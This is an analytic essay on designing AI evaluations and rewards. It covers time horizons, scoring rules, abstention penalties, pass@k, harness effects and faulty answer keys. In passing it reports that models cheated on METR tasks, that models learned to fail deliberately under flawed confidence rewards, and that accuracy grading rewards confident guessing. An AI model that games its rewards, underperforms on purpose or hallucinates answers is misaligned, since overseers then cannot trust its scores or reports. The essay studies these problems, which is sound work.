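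Some evidence against this explanation predates it. The 2022 paper rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit for overlapping words, and the jumps remained. That check is weaker than it looks, because one of those metrics, BLEU, counts matching runs of up to four words, so its score is also nonlinear in per-word accuracy. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) offers a better test. It followed models through training on two multiple-choice exams and measured the probability they gave to the correct choice, as well as the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the truth. Both measures are continuous, yet they began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value.

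*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that jumps remain in modular arithmetic and a few other tasks whatever the metric. It also criticises the criterion Schaeffer and colleagues used to count emergent abilities, which divides the total gain across a series of models by the median gain from one model to the next. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a total gain of 85 points and a median gain of 10, a ratio of 8.5. The criterion required a ratio of 100, so it would miss what most people would call a jump.

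The metric probably explains many, but not all, of the reported jumps. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the dispute is also about what it means to have mastered a task. A ten-digit account number with nine correct digits is useless, so a customer does experience a sudden improvement when the model gets all ten right. A forecaster should still track accuracy per digit, because it starts rising long before the full numbers become usable.

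### Success rates and time horizons

Another kind of tolerance sets how often the system as a whole may fail. The best-known example comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured in the time a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR times people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

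METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports horizons at 80%, and these are much shorter. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. The curve is logistic, meaning that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. Two points on such a line fix the rest:

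| Required success rate | GPT-5's horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | about 9 minutes (extrapolated) |
| 99% | about half a minute (extrapolated) |

The last row is only a rough guide. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. The assumption of a straight line is also doubtful. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 models without that assumption. It found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls within that 2-to-30-minute range, so a slightly different success threshold could change the horizon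 substantially.

A 50% horizon reflects average success across tasks, and a model may be much more reliable on some than on others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who can tell these groups apart in advance could delegate the first third quite safely.

Horizons have since grown so long that they are hard to measure with the test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's January suite (METR, 2026) has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. In November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,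 Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, a model's 80% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon in about nine months, if the gap between GPT-5's two horizons is typical.

Estimated time horizons are much shorter for work inside AI companies. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the 80% horizon on companies' internal tasks at roughly 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's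 chart are 33 and 41 times longer.

Part of that gap may come from the 80% threshold itself. Naam discusses the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible. If 15% are impossible, a model needs to solve 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall, but only 59% to reach 50%. If more than a fifth are impossible at every length, no model has an 80% horizon.

The rest probably comes from how success is defined. METR's *Research Update* describes a small experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 real programming tasks, and 38% of its attempts passed the projects' own tests. Reviewers read 15 of the submissions and found none that the projects could have used unchanged. Those that passed the tests still needed about 26 minutes of repair on average. Whether such a submission counts as a success depends on whether someone is available to repair it.

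### Squared error and blurred forecasts

A loss function, which a model is trained to reduce, sets a tolerance even though it has no pass mark, because it determines the penalty for an error of each size. Under squared error, doubling an error quadruples the penalty.

Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two neighbouring towns, with equal chances, and leave the other dry. The table adds up the squared errors for both towns:

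| Forecast for A / B | Storm hits A | Storm hits B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm / 0 mm | 0 | 800 | 400 |
| 0 mm / 0 mm | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 10 mm / 10 mm | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The winning forecast is drizzle in both towns, which is certain not to happen. If the errors were not squared, all three forecasts would tie at 20. Under exact match, the first would win, because it is right half the time and the others are never right.

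A forecast that puts a real storm in the wrong place is penalized twice, once for missing the storm and once for predicting a false one. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) works out how it affects a trained model. If the true weather has standard deviation 1, and the forecast has standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the truth, the expected squared error is 1 + σ² − 2ρσ, which is smallest when σ = ρ. At a correlation of 0.6, a model minimizes its error by shrinking every swing in the weather to 60% of its real size. The error is then 0.64, compared with 0.80 for a forecast with realistic swings.

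The same position error is penalized more when the weather feature is small. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) calculates that the penalty for a 50 km displacement is 1,600 times larger for a thunderstorm system than for a wave that spans much of the planet. That figure uses an approximation for small displacements, and the paper's full formula gives about 1,300. Under the full formula, the penalty for placing a thunderstorm pattern 50 km off is about twice the penalty for leaving it out.

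*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) changes the objective by filtering the squared error, so that at longer lead times the loss excludes details too fine to predict, and adds a separate term to keep the forecast sharp. The 2025 paper on the double penalty instead splits the error into two parts, one for patterns with the wrong strength and one for patterns in the wrong place, so that a model can no longer lower its loss by making patterns weaker. Retraining GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, with this loss improved the finest detail it could resolve from about 1,250 km to 160 km.

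Other recent models, such as AIFS-CRPS from the European weather centre ECMWF and Google DeepMind's FGN, produce many forecasts and train on the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is what happened, and X and X′ are two forecasts drawn at random from the set. A lower score is better, and the second term lowers the score when the forecasts differ from each other. For town A, a set with half its forecasts at 20 mm and half at zero scores 10 − 5 = 5, whether 20 mm falls or none. A set that always forecasts 10 mm scores 10 in either case. Training on this score therefore favours forecasts that each look like real weather.

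At a correlation of 0.6, the sharp, realistic forecast scores 25% worse on squared error than the blurred one, so a customer who compares models on that metric would choose the blurred one. That is the right choice for an electricity company planning for average demand, because it needs the mean. But an official deciding whether to issue a flood warning needs to know that 20 mm of rain is possible.

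### Setting the threshold by cost

The electricity company and the flood official differ in what their errors cost, and those costs can be turned into a threshold. Let p be the probability that an answer is good enough to use, c_FA the cost of a false accept and c_FR the cost of a false reject. Accepting the answer costs (1 − p) × c_FA on average, and rejecting it costs p × c_FR. Accepting is cheaper when

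p > c_FA / (c_FA + c_FR)

Someone who hands tasks to an AI agent without checking the results can err by handing over a task the agent botches or by doing a task by hand that the agent could have done. If the two errors are equally harmful, the agent should have at least a 50% chance of success before it gets the task. The threshold rises to 80% if a botched task is four times as harmful as unnecessary manual work, and to 99% if it is 99 times as harmful. METR's 50% horizon is therefore the right one for this decision only if a botched task does no more harm than the unnecessary work. That may be true of a throwaway script, but it is very unlikely to be true of a payment system.

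The rule can also set a numeric margin. Suppose analysts review a sample of chart readings and find that they could use 95% of those that are 1% off, 75% of those that are 3% off and 40% of those that are 5% off. If putting a bad number in a report does three times as much harm as rechecking a good one, at least 75% of the readings at the margin should be usable, so the margin should be 3%. If the two errors are equally harmful, the margin should be between 3% and 5%. A designer can also build the ratio of harms into the score by deducting points for wrong answers.

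### The argument from inductive risk

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner used this kind of reasoning to argue that scientists cannot avoid value judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient takes much stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill people. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

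Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject a hypothesis. They can report how probable it is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. A scientist couldn't choose one threshold anyway, because the same result serves many purposes. The evidence that a batch of vaccine is safe might be good enough for animals but not for children.

Heather Douglas revived Rudner's position in 2000. She argued that scientists make judgements long before they have a probability to report, and that errors in any of these judgements can have harmful consequences. Her main example was research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, where pathologists who examined the same liver slides disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Calling a borderline slide cancerous risks needless regulation, while calling it healthy risks harm to the public, and the final probability depends on those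 calls. Douglas held that values may influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but are not a reason to believe that a claim is true.

Rudner's argument applies directly to any score with a pass mark. When a benchmark's builders allow a 5% error on every number, they in effect decide for every user how serious it is to accept a bad answer relative to rejecting a good one, though they may never have considered the question.

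Jeffrey's proposal works well for published evaluations. METR releases its raw data, so a company that considers a false accept nine times as bad as a false reject can look up a 90% horizon, and ChartAgent reports accuracy at several tolerances. The proposal doesn't work for a reward function, because training uses the number immediately, with no reader in between to weigh the errors differently. The designer therefore has to choose how to weigh them.

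Douglas's rejoinder applies even to work as careful as METR's. METR estimates a task's difficulty from the people who finished it and leaves out those who failed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for the failures lengthens the horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changes the doubling time. METR's staff also review runs in which a model may have cheated and decide whether to rescore them. Like Douglas's borderline slides, these cases require judgment, and which error is worse depends on who uses the result. A regulator worried about dangerous capabilities would rather overstate what a model can do, while a company about to rely on the model would rather understate it. With one or two such choices, an evaluator can publish every version of the score, but ten yes-or-no choices produce 1,024 versions.

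## Deciding which outputs and attempts count

A grader can apply a tolerance only when it finds an answer to compare. In some replies it finds none, because the model refused, ran out of time or used an unexpected format. The designer has to decide how those replies affect the score, and also how to count "I don't know" answers and repeated attempts at a task.

### Replies without a readable answer

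Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. The grader finds an answer in 80 of the replies, and 60 of those answers are right. The score is 60/80 = 75% if the designer leaves out the 20 unreadable replies, and 60/100 = 60% if they count as wrong. Leaving them out amounts to assuming that the model was right as often in those replies as in the rest. If the grader could find every answer, the score could be anything from 60% to 80%.

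The choice of denominator can change which model scores higher. If one model gives 80 readable answers to 100 questions and gets 60 right, while a rival gives 95 and gets 66 right, the first scores higher on readable answers (75% to 69%) but lower on all questions (60% to 66%). Dropping unreadable replies can also make the test easier. If the first model ran out of time on the 20 hardest questions, its 75% covers only the 80 easier ones.

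How to score a missing answer should depend on why it is missing. A server crash isn't evidence of the model's ability, so the evaluator should run the question again. A timeout should count as a failure if users face the same limit, but not if the evaluator set the limit to save money. Refusing a harmless chemistry question is a failure, but refusing to help with a poison is a success. A format error is a failure when another program has to read the output, but otherwise it is mostly an inconvenience. If the evaluator reports 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 unreadable, and explains what caused the unreadable ones, readers can calculate whichever score they need.

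Parsing rules can change a score even when every reply is readable. One model's GSM8K results varied by more than 35 points across Verma's three ways of extracting a number. Rules for recognising an abstention can also change scores. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gave one point for a right answer, none for an abstention and minus three for a wrong answer. Two ways of scoring a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, differed by 0.309 points per question, and 0.273 of that came from how they recognised abstentions. One method had a language model judge whether the reply attempted an answer, while the other searched the first sentence for an abstention phrase. For comparison, reclassifying nine replies in every hundred from "abstained" to "wrong" would lower the score by 0.27 points per question.

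On 240 randomly chosen replies, the language model agreed with carefully checked labels 97.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for a fixed-rule grader that used the first-sentence search. A fixed rule therefore isn't automatically the safe choice, though language models may not be better everywhere. Evaluators can publish whichever rule they use. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, includes the search pattern for multiple-choice answers and a section on the model that checks whether two answers are equal.

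### Why guessing pays

Most tests give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that abstaining is then never the best strategy. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and some possible answer always has a p above zero, so giving that answer scores higher on average than abstaining.

Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. A model that invents a birthday for each of 1,000 strangers will get about three right and 997 wrong, yet it will score higher than a model that admits ignorance every time. When the researchers asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

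Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its rubric may still score an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details. They conclude that adding more tests for hallucinations (confident, plausible falsehoods) won't help much, because developers would still choose models by the many scores that reward guessing.

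The mathematics of this argument is sound, but its claim about developers is harder to prove. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, yet it is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors. The comparison shows that accuracy can mislead, and that a company can release the more careful model even though it scores lower.

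### Confidence targets

The remedy in the 2025 paper is to tell the model a confidence target t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 and an abstention 0. A guess with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is above t, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above t. This is the same as the cost-based acceptance rule, except that the costs are part of the score.

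| Target t | Penalty for an error | Guess held with 60% confidence | With 80% | With 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 | +0.5 |

The 2025 paper lists the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but that is a slip, and the 2026 paper uses 3.

Examiners have long deducted points for wrong answers, as in earlier versions of the American SAT and Indian entrance exams for engineering and medicine. Kalai and colleagues propose that mainstream benchmarks do the same and state the penalty in the question itself. People can't agree on how bad a typical wrong answer is, because that depends on the user. If the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a cautious or a bold model wins, but a single model can come first at every penalty if it is told the penalty and adapts.

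The 2026 paper calls this an open rubric and describes it as a reward of 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty version, so the incentives are the same.

To see how scoring affects a developer's choices, Kalai and colleagues took four leading models of late 2025 and added a simple safeguard. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The published average scores imply these shares of right and wrong answers:

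| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of GPT-5's errors and a seventh of its right answers. Most people who look up facts would accept that trade, yet accuracy fell for all four models. When one point was deducted for each error, all four scored higher with the safeguard, and GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

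The safeguard also helped at every penalty once the questions stated the rubric. But at zero penalty the procedure was different, because the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Stating the rubric also affected accuracy by itself. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told always to give its best guess, presumably because it had been declining about a third of the questions.

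At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely put a confidence target in their questions. Someone who asks about a lift's weight limit expects the model to take into account that a wrong number could be dangerous. An open rubric tests only whether the model can follow a stated threshold, which is easier to grade but still difficult for models.

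### Do models obey the stated rule?

In November 2026, Moon tested this on 12 small open models, from four families at three training stages each. Moon asked short factual questions and stated the scoring rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording.

When the prompt stated the rule with a threshold of t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Moon then added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", and abstention rose to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. In the worst case, a model declined 40% of the questions at a low threshold but answered them at a higher one, which fits no consistent reading of the rule.

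To rule out the possibility that the models simply lacked an estimate of their confidence, Moon gave them, for 50 questions, a prompt containing a candidate answer, the probability that it was right, and the rule. The model only had to choose between giving the answer and abstaining. An answer with a 70% chance of being right should be given at t = 0.5 and withheld at t = 0.9. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where a model that follows the rule scores 1 and one that ignores the threshold scores 0.

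A benchmark's total score alone might not show all this. At t = 0.75, a model that abstains on 91% of questions and answers the other 9% incorrectly scores −0.27. The 12 models scored between −1.08 and −0.23 without the extra line, so this model would have ranked near the top. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold, and which questions it chooses to answer.

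These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. The four models in the 2026 paper did abstain more as t rose, but not nearly enough at the higher penalties. So failing to abstain more as t rises may be a weakness of small models, while overconfidence affects both groups.

Designers could apply the threshold outside the model instead. Moon asked the models whether their own answers were correct, used labelled questions to convert the replies into probabilities, and compared these with t in ordinary code. Raising t can never make such a system answer more questions. It beat the models' own decisions at t = 0.5 when the labelled questions came from the same test. When those questions came from a different trivia collection, it did worse at t = 0.75 than the models did with the "I abstain" line. The method therefore needs labelled questions much like the ones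 users will ask.

Some evidence suggests that models contain information about what they can't answer but don't act on it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten open models just before they began to reply to unanswerable questions. The models leaned towards answering 27% of these questions, although their internal signals distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance. A small classifier using those signals made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own leanings did.

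### Scoring the confidence itself

A designer can avoid choosing a threshold by asking for a confidence level with each answer and scoring both. The scoring rule must then reward honest reports of confidence. Such a rule is called proper, meaning that a model whose answer has probability p of being right gets the best expected score by reporting a confidence of p.

The Brier score is proper, meaning that the expected score is best when the reported confidence, c, equals the probability, p, that the answer is right. With the sign flipped so that higher is better, a right answer scores −(1 − c)² and a wrong one −c², so the expected score is −p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c². If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, reporting 60% gives an expected score of −0.24, reporting 50% gives −0.25 and reporting 100% gives −0.40.

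Penalizing the plain gap between confidence and truth, without squaring it, fails this test, though the rule looks just as reasonable. Honestly reporting 60% confidence brings an average penalty of 0.48, while claiming certainty brings only 0.40, so the rule rewards exaggeration. The log-loss used in pretraining is proper, and so is the continuous ranked probability score used for weather forecasts.

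A proper scoring rule rewards a model for reporting its confidence honestly, but not necessarily for giving a good answer. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out when these two goals conflict. Under the Brier score alone, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct gets an average reward of −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 when p is 60%. A model that deliberately writes nonsense and reports 0% confidence gets a higher reward, 0.

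Adding a point for a correct answer solves the problem, provided the weight on the Brier part does not exceed 1. At a weight of 1, the honest model scores p − p(1 − p) = p², or 0.36 in the example, and a better answer always scores higher. At a weight of 2, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, which is again less than nonsense would score. With the logarithmic score, any positive weight leaves some hard questions on which failing deliberately scores higher, because the penalty for uncertainty grows too quickly when p is small. In training experiments, Tan and colleagues found that models learned to fail on selected questions under the flawed rewards and resisted doing so under the sound ones.

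They also connect these rewards to confidence targets. Suppose a model reports 80%. The designer can treat it as having answered at every threshold below 80% and abstained at every threshold above, then add up the results. If w(t) is the weight given to threshold t, the rewards for right and wrong answers are

right: f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt  wrong: g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

Setting w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the correctness-plus-Brier reward. A designer who picks this reward puts three quarters of the weight on thresholds below 50%. That may suit a trivia app, but a medical assistant probably needs more weight on high thresholds.

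Weighting every threshold equally penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, claiming 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.13 and claiming 50% lowers it by 0.05, whereas under the correctness-plus-Brier reward either claim lowers it by 0.04. Tan and colleagues found that trained models tend to err in the direction their reward penalizes less, so a designer who prefers underconfidence to overconfidence can choose the reward accordingly.

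### At least once, or every time

If a system succeeds with probability p on each of k independent attempts, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and every time with probability pᵏ. Researchers call these measures pass@k and pass^k. At k = 10, a system that solves a task 90% of the time scores nearly 100% on pass@k and 35% on pass^k.

Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is the right measure when there is a reliable way to identify the successful attempt. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can request ten proofs and keep the one that passes. Someone who asks ten times about a drug interaction and gets two different answers has no such program, so pass@10 isn't useful to them. An unattended system that processes invoices needs to succeed every time.

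For harmful behaviour, requiring only one success across several attempts becomes the pessimistic measure, and requiring success on every attempt becomes the optimistic one. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, a test with three tries per question will miss it 99.7% of the time. Over 1,000 independent uses, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63%. An attacker can retry as often as the system allows, so a safety test should count an attack as successful if any attempt produces a dangerous answer.

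The formulas assume that each attempt is a fresh draw with the same odds, and the same average can hide very different systems:

| System with a 90% average | At least once in ten tries | Every time in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Solves every task 90% of the time | Nearly 100% | 35% |
| Always solves nine tasks in ten, never the tenth | 90% | 90% |

Real systems fall between the two. Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, ran models repeatedly on programming tasks and found that the average pass rate overstated the share of tasks they solved on every run by up to 17.8 percentage points. The gap was largest for models with middling pass rates. If a model had a 50% chance of passing each task, the gap would have been 25 points after only two runs, so much of the failure must come from tasks that a model reliably gets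 wrong.

Kim, Gu and colleagues found the same tendency in 2026 on school mathematics problems whose numbers can be varied. Capable models failed systematically on certain versions of a problem. This pattern makes rare failures easier to measure. Ordinarily, an evaluator needs about 300,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100,000 runs. Kim and colleagues cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156 by concentrating on the versions where models were most likely to fail.

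Ten successes in ten attempts are weak evidence that a system is reliable. If the evaluator initially treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the chance that the next ten attempts also all succeed is 11/21, or about 52%. *Don’t Pass@𝑘* recommends replacing pass@k with this kind of Bayesian estimate, reported with its uncertainty, when ranking models. In tests on competition mathematics, rankings based on it stabilized after far fewer attempts. This makes rankings less noisy, but the designer still has to decide whether one success is enough.

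### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind built a benchmark around the difference between the two measures. Its technical report of 24 November, *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), describes 544 elementary questions in text and pictures, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). Each family has a seed question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout.

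The exam scores each model on success within four tries (family pass@4) and on consistent success across repeated tries and variations (family pass^4). In the technical report's main comparison, 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic score between 98.5% and 100% on the first measure and between 18.6% and 92.4% on the second. The five best of all 18 models tested get 96% to 98% of single answers right and average 85.8% for consistency.

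*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) gives a slightly narrower range of 99.3% to 100% on the first measure for the top twelve models, and names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the most consistent. Rojas also takes that model's 92.4% to mean that it gets about one easy question in thirteen wrong. But the score counts families of questions, and one wrong answer can fail a whole family. If each of a family's four questions runs four times, a model has to get all 16 answers right to pass. With independent errors and 98% accuracy, it would pass only 72% of families. The best models do better, so their errors must cluster in particular families. Visual perception accounts for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helps much less there than on text.

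How Kelly and colleagues chose the questions limits what 92.4% can mean. A seed question qualified only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to find it simple, relatable and shocking for a leading model to fail. The exam therefore can't estimate how often a model fails on easy questions in general, which is almost certainly less often than it fails on the exam. The exam is better suited to comparing models, but the five used for selection came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so questions that only other companies' models get wrong could not qualify.

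### The harness as part of the result

Kelly and colleagues restricted their exam to single replies so that scores would reflect the model and not the software around it. Tests of longer tasks can't isolate the model this way, because they need a harness to pass the model's actions to the environment and control what the model sees next. The choice of harness can change a score by more than the difference between the scores of two leading models.

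ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments by exploring them. Mowshowitz quotes figures from ARC Prize, the test's organiser, showing that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard set-up, almost nine points more than Astra. Comparing Claude's 79% with Astra's 100% would instead put OpenAI's model 21 points ahead.

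The standard set-up measures how well a model performs with an interface that its developer didn't design, under the same conditions as other models. That makes it the fairer basis for ranking models and the better guide for a company that plans to connect a model to its own software. It isn't perfectly neutral, because any interface will be more similar to what some models were trained on than to what others were.

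The adapted set-up measures a model and its supporting software together. Its score matters to customers if the product they buy includes the same software, and to a regulator who wants to know what the model can do, because 70.3% would badly understate that. But a 100% score in one company's adapted set-up can't show that its model beats a rival's unless somebody has put equal effort into adapting the test for the rival.

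Readers can make these distinctions only if the score is reported with its set-up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for an earlier version of the model, reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in a sentence that doesn't mention the set-up, so readers can't tell from that sentence alone whether to compare the result with the later 100% or the later 70.3%.

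## Choosing who or what settles correctness

Tolerances, denominators and penalties all depend on knowing which answers are right. The designer has to pick an authority to judge correctness, such as a written answer key, human experts, a proof checker, another model or user votes. The authority's mistakes become false accepts and false rejects in the score.

### Answer keys and their errors

An answer key is easy to apply and scores the same answer the same way every time, so anyone can rerun the test. But it contains any mistakes its writers made. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) re-examined samples from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of its questions contain errors. In virology, 57% of the questions checked had an error. Some errors are copying mistakes, where the source's answer is B but the key lists C. Other questions lack the context needed to answer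 them.

Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model with perfect knowledge scores 97%. A model that scores 98% must have matched some of the wrong answers, perhaps because its training data included the key.

Strong models can also help to find the errors. In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key's, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). Yue and Vance could resolve 63 of these disputes. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. One disputed question asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects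 America's net exports and GDP. The key's answer is that both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because GDP counts only what a country produces itself.

The method depends on models rarely making the same mistake. Suppose each model gets a tenth of the questions wrong, independently of the others, and picks at random among three wrong options. The chance that all 12 models give the same wrong answer to a question is 3 × (1/30)¹², or about one in 180 quadrillion. If all 12 gave the same answer and it differed from the answer key, the key would almost always be wrong.

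Real models do share mistakes, though. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models both got a question about an image wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when the questions were shuffled. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) attributes such shared errors to overlapping training text and similar training objectives. Using models from three companies therefore gives less protection than it seems to.

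When models unanimously disagree with an answer key, that is good evidence against the key only if shared mistakes are rarer than wrong keys. This was evidently true of leading models on MMLU, but it becomes less likely as questions get harder. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each of many medical questions. When all eight agreed, the answer was wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three standard tests and 79% of the time on a test written to challenge experts. These figures treat the key as correct, so they must include some cases where the key was wrong, but hardly enough to explain 79%. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a hand check of three suspect items from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. One probably had a wrong key, one was ambiguous, and on the third the models had chosen a wrong option.

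Requiring unanimity also misses many errors. An earlier expert review had corrected 85 wrong keys among Yue and Vance's questions, and the models unanimously opposed only 34 of them, so the method would have missed the other 51 (60%). A bad key goes undetected if even one model dissents from the others, or if the models make the same mistake as the key writer and therefore agree with the key.

Flagging an answer key when a large majority of models agree on another answer, rather than requiring all of them to agree, catches more wrong keys but also flags more correct ones. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of medical questions in which Claude Opus 5.5 first chose its own answer and then judged the key, without seeing other models' answers. A second reviewer was told to defend the key, and the audit counted the key as wrong only if that reviewer also rejected it. This happened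 for 59 of the 94 unsolved questions where at least eight of twelve models agreed on another answer. The audit rejected 125 questions in total. Removing them raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and changed the ranking only by separating two models that had been tied. Since the auditor was a model, doctors still need to review those 125 questions.

Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab look for faulty answer keys without requiring models to agree. If all questions on a test measure the same ability, models that do well overall should also do better on each question. A question that weak models get right and strong models get wrong breaks this pattern, so the researchers send it to a language model for a first check. This method can catch a faulty key even when several models give the keyed answer, but not when all of them do.

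### Experts and the "six or seven" problems

An answer key can't cover every acceptable answer when the answer is a long argument, so someone has to read it. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that its contributors have solved but not yet published. In its second round, in June 2026, 30 specialists refereed 39 solutions from four systems without knowing which system wrote each one.

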